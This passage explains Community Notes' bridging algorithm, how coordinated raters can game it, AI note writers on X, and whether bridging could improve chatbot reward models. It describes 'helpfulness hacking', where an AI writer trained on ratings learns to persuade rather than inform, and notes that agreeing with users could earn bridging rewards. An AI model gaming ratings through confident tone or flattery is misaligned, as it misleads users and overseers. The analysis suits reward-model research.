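Marketplace ratings also belong to lasting identities. A seller with 2,000 positive ratings has a lot to lose by cheating the next buyer, and would start again from zero under a new name. When eBay introduced feedback in 1996, any member could comment on any other, but it later accepted ratings only from the two parties to a sale. The company behind a chatbot has a reputation too, but a heart doesn't go on a public record that the next user consults. Users have no public record as raters either, so someone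 who presses thumbs-down on every true answer doesn't hurt their own reputation.

Finally, people who read marketplace ratings can adjust for inflated scores. Experienced travellers know that 4.6 stars is a mediocre score on Airbnb and look through the comments for the word "noisy", though Holtz and Fradkin point out that newcomers often don't know this. Nobody reads reactions to a chatbot this way, so a reward model will give less weight to hearts given out of politeness only if its developers have found a way to distinguish them from other reactions.

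## Community Notes and agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays the successful notes under the posts. The system started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

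Community Notes rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as *bridging*. Volunteers can rate any note they like, and some will approve of a note mainly because it embarrasses a politician they dislike. If X simply counted votes, the political side with more raters could decide which notes appear. Bridging allows for political loyalty as a predictable bias, much as experienced Airbnb guests allow for generous star ratings.

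### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the scoring method while they worked at Twitter. A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0 and, in the current version, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a general mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last two terms are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

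The model finds the scores that best reproduce all the ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. This technique, called matrix factorisation, became famous through a Netflix competition to predict how people would rate films. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that, in practice, raters' viewpoint scores closely follow political ideology, with the left at the negative end and the right at the positive end.

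X displays a note only if its helpfulness, i_n, is at least 0.40. Suppose one camp of raters has a viewpoint score of −0.5 and the other +0.5, nobody is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.2. The two camps rate two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes from the first camp | 90 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful votes from the second camp | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All helpful votes | 92 of 120 (77%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
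| Halfway between the camps' approval rates | 50% | 75% |
| Helpfulness, after subtracting μ | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Fitting a note amounts to drawing a line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint score, and its height at a viewpoint of zero, minus μ, is the note's helpfulness. For note A, the line falls steeply from 90% to 10% and passes through 50% in the middle. Another hundred votes from the first camp, split in the same way, would not raise the line. X would therefore display B but not A, although A has three times as many helpful votes.

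If only one camp rates a note, many different lines fit equally well. The model chooses between them by penalising large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes as much of the support as it can to viewpoint. If a large number of raters from the second camp all found a note helpful and nobody else rated it, its helpfulness would be about 0.36, just too low. With equal penalties it would be 0.64, and X would display the note. (These calculations hold the raters' scores fixed, whereas the real system estimates everything together.)

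The same rule can hide a correct note. If 90% of one camp and 20% of the other find a note helpful, it scores 0.35. The score is the same whether the second camp objects to slanted wording or to a fact it dislikes. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that bridging needs some agreement across the divide and could, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial topics. But they report that in practice it also produced good notes on contentious ones.

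The 2022 version also excluded raters whose ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. Only ratings made before the verdict appeared counted, so nobody could pass by copying it. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of the raters. Like the checks on paid annotators, the 66% rule could exclude honest raters who were in the minority.

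### Accuracy, coverage and speed

In December 2021, Twitter surveyed its users to compare this approach with a simpler rule that accepted any note with at least 84% helpful votes. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, and those who saw notes chosen by the simpler rule were 22% less likely. Democrats rated the matrix factorisation notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

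In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was 26%. The first result may have been partly luck, because Twitter used that survey to choose among several scoring methods, much as developers use private Arena tests to choose among versions of a chatbot. The second survey also included notes that scored too low for public display, which could have weakened the effect.

A note with wide appeal isn't necessarily accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This result is reassuring, but the study covers a subject with many authoritative sources and predates X allowing AI writers.

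Most notes never appear in public. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and 88.1% needed more ratings. Notes can lack a verdict because too few people have rated them, even if those raters agree. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for display.

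Waiting for ratings also delays notes. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, but a note can't affect earlier reposts. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that public criticism of the delays led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

### Coordinated raters

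To get a note published, a coordinated group needs enough raters who appear to disagree with one another. Its members can create that appearance by choosing their ratings strategically, because a rater's viewpoint score depends only on past ratings. Selvam and colleagues simulated such a group using X's public data and found that fewer than ten added ratings would have lifted up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness over the publication threshold, and up to 31.6% of all notes that had fallen short of it.

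They also prove that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes increase its helpfulness score. The core model is therefore not strategyproof, and someone who wants a note to appear may gain by rating it "not helpful".

The simulation covered only the core model, and X has other defences. X looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, checks how a note would score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. Before the study appeared, X also began recalculating a note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. A group can't be sure that X will ask its members for ratings, as with the lottery for conference reviewers. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X. The published results don't show how much manipulation the combined defences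 stop.

Coordinated raters can also keep notes from appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who marked down helpful notes with one political slant and rated everything else honestly. Once they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. This took far more raters than the handful of accounts in the other simulation, but it suppressed a whole category of notes instead of promoting a single one. Neither simulation measures how often people attempt such manipulation on X.

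*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) identifies another weakness in the model, which gives careful and careless raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. The paper proposes a modified model intended to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better.

### Using the ratings as a reward

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes and training them on the ratings, while people still decide which notes appear. The team, which included X staff, called the training method "reinforcement learning from community feedback", a name also used for the citation-based training described earlier.

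A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The system would then combine these predictions into the note's expected helpfulness score and use that as the reward. With the numbers from the table, a draft like A would earn 0.30 and one like B 0.55, so training would push the writer towards notes like B. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled votes would score A slightly higher.

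Li and colleagues warn that a writer trained this way may learn to persuade instead of inform, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Suppose 60% of one camp and 50% of the other would rate a draft helpful, giving it a score of 0.35. If a more confident tone adds 15 percentage points in both camps, the score rises to 0.50 and X displays the note, although its facts are the same. The viewpoint term can't account for the extra support because it comes equally from both sides.

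They also expect a writer that maximises the predicted score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest giving it an extra reward for trying new approaches. To help raters resist polished but false notes, they suggest having one AI system attack a note while another defends it. Raters would then judge the arguments, although the more persuasive system might win even when it is wrong.

### What AI writers have done so far

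X admitted AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025 and lets outside developers run them. The number of notes a writer may submit depends on its success rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A writer may submit 50 notes a day at a success rate of 10% and 500 at 20%. Developers therefore have a reason to pursue high ratings even if they never train a model on those ratings.

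Li and Bakker ran an AI writer for Community Notes for three months from November 2025. It used existing language models that were given instructions but not trained on ratings, and it published 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote about the same posts. Left-wing, neutral and right-wing raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. Among neutral raters, the advantage was about ten percentage points.

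Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the model's penalties pull the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

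The reasons raters can attach to their ratings suggest why the AI notes did well. On average, raters praised the sources in 58.2% of an AI note's favourable ratings, compared with 51.2% for a human note. Critics called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes, but marked them as incorrect about as often. They did so in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. AI notes received a smaller share of critical ratings, so complaints about errors may have been rarer overall. However, nobody independently checked the facts, and the clearest advantages were in tone and sources. Critics also said more often that the AI notes were unnecessary, typically because the AI writer had tried to correct a joke or an opinion.

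X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, comes closer to the proposal. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data, using information about which notes people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't describe the reward in enough detail to tell whether it combines predictions for different types of rater.

The ratings also affect the rest of the process. One model selects posts that are likely to receive a helpful note. Each writing model then produces up to three drafts, and another model, trained partly on past verdicts and raters' reasons, picks the best. A second version of Grok predicts whether raters will find the note helpful and can reject it. It does much the same job as a reward model, but it learned from verdicts based on agreement across viewpoints instead of simple preferences. The Community Writer can delete a published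 note after as few as three ratings if a helpful verdict looks unlikely. One component compares images in a post with screenshots of the sources the note cites, which checks something other than popularity.

In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. It also improved on the slow start of Li and Bakker's writer. When it and someone else both wrote about a post, its note came first 60% of the time. This is strong evidence that it can satisfy raters quickly, but the evaluation measures ratings, speed and views, not accuracy. The evaluation also doesn't compare the two writing models, so the effect of training on the ratings is unknown.

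On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues interpret this to mean that volunteers were content with the AI note. Volunteers may also write less when an AI usually writes a note first, a risk Li and colleagues had identified.

Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft some notes and revise them in response to volunteers' ratings and written suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that the revisions improved helpfulness scores, though suggestions from people with extreme viewpoint scores were associated with smaller improvements. Yet only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. X can generate drafts much faster than the number of volunteers willing to rate them grows. The median collaborative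 note had five raters, and only 41% of those who had rated a first version came back to rate the second.

### Would bridging help other reward models?

The formula is easy to adapt to choices between two answers. A rater's leniency drops out, because it would raise both answers equally. If q is an answer's quality and v its viewpoint score, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B + f_u × (v_A − v_B)))).

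The developer would estimate all the terms but reward the chatbot only for q. This could stop a camp that supplies most of the labels from imposing its politics on everyone. Taking the median of labellers' preferences limits the effect of individual exaggeration but still lets a camp with more than half the labellers decide the outcome.

Bridging would do little about the twenty friends who swung a vote between two equally good answers, because it corrects for one camp having more voters than the other. Suppose the 100 voters are divided equally between two political camps. If ten friends belong to each camp and the strangers split evenly, A gets 60% in both camps, which looks like broad agreement. If all twenty friends belong to the same camp, A gets 70% there and 50% in the other, and the midpoint is still 60%.

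The model could separate friends from strangers only if friendship explained enough of the disagreement in the data. X uses a single viewpoint score, which mostly reflects politics. More scores could capture more kinds of division, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the extra scores may pick up differences in taste, such as whether people like humour. A note might then need approval from both people who enjoy jokes and people who don't. That might be useful for a chatbot, since it would discount a style that only some annotators like, but it would not remove a preference for long or confident answers that nearly everyone shares.

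Most preference datasets also lack the information needed to estimate raters' viewpoints. The developer has to know which ratings came from the same person and needs a fair number of them. In the 2022 data, after Twitter had removed the least active raters and least rated notes, each rater had given 38 ratings on average and each note had received 18. Many preference pairs have only one judge, and many public datasets don't identify raters. A reward model could estimate an answer's quality and viewpoint from its text, which would reduce the need for several people to judge the same pair, but the developer would still need each rater's history.

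Chatbot feedback has a further problem because users rate replies to their own messages. Left-wing and right-wing users may both press thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees with them. Agreeing with the user then appears to please both camps, and a bridging score could reward it. The developer would have to show each reply to people from the other camp as well to expose the bias.
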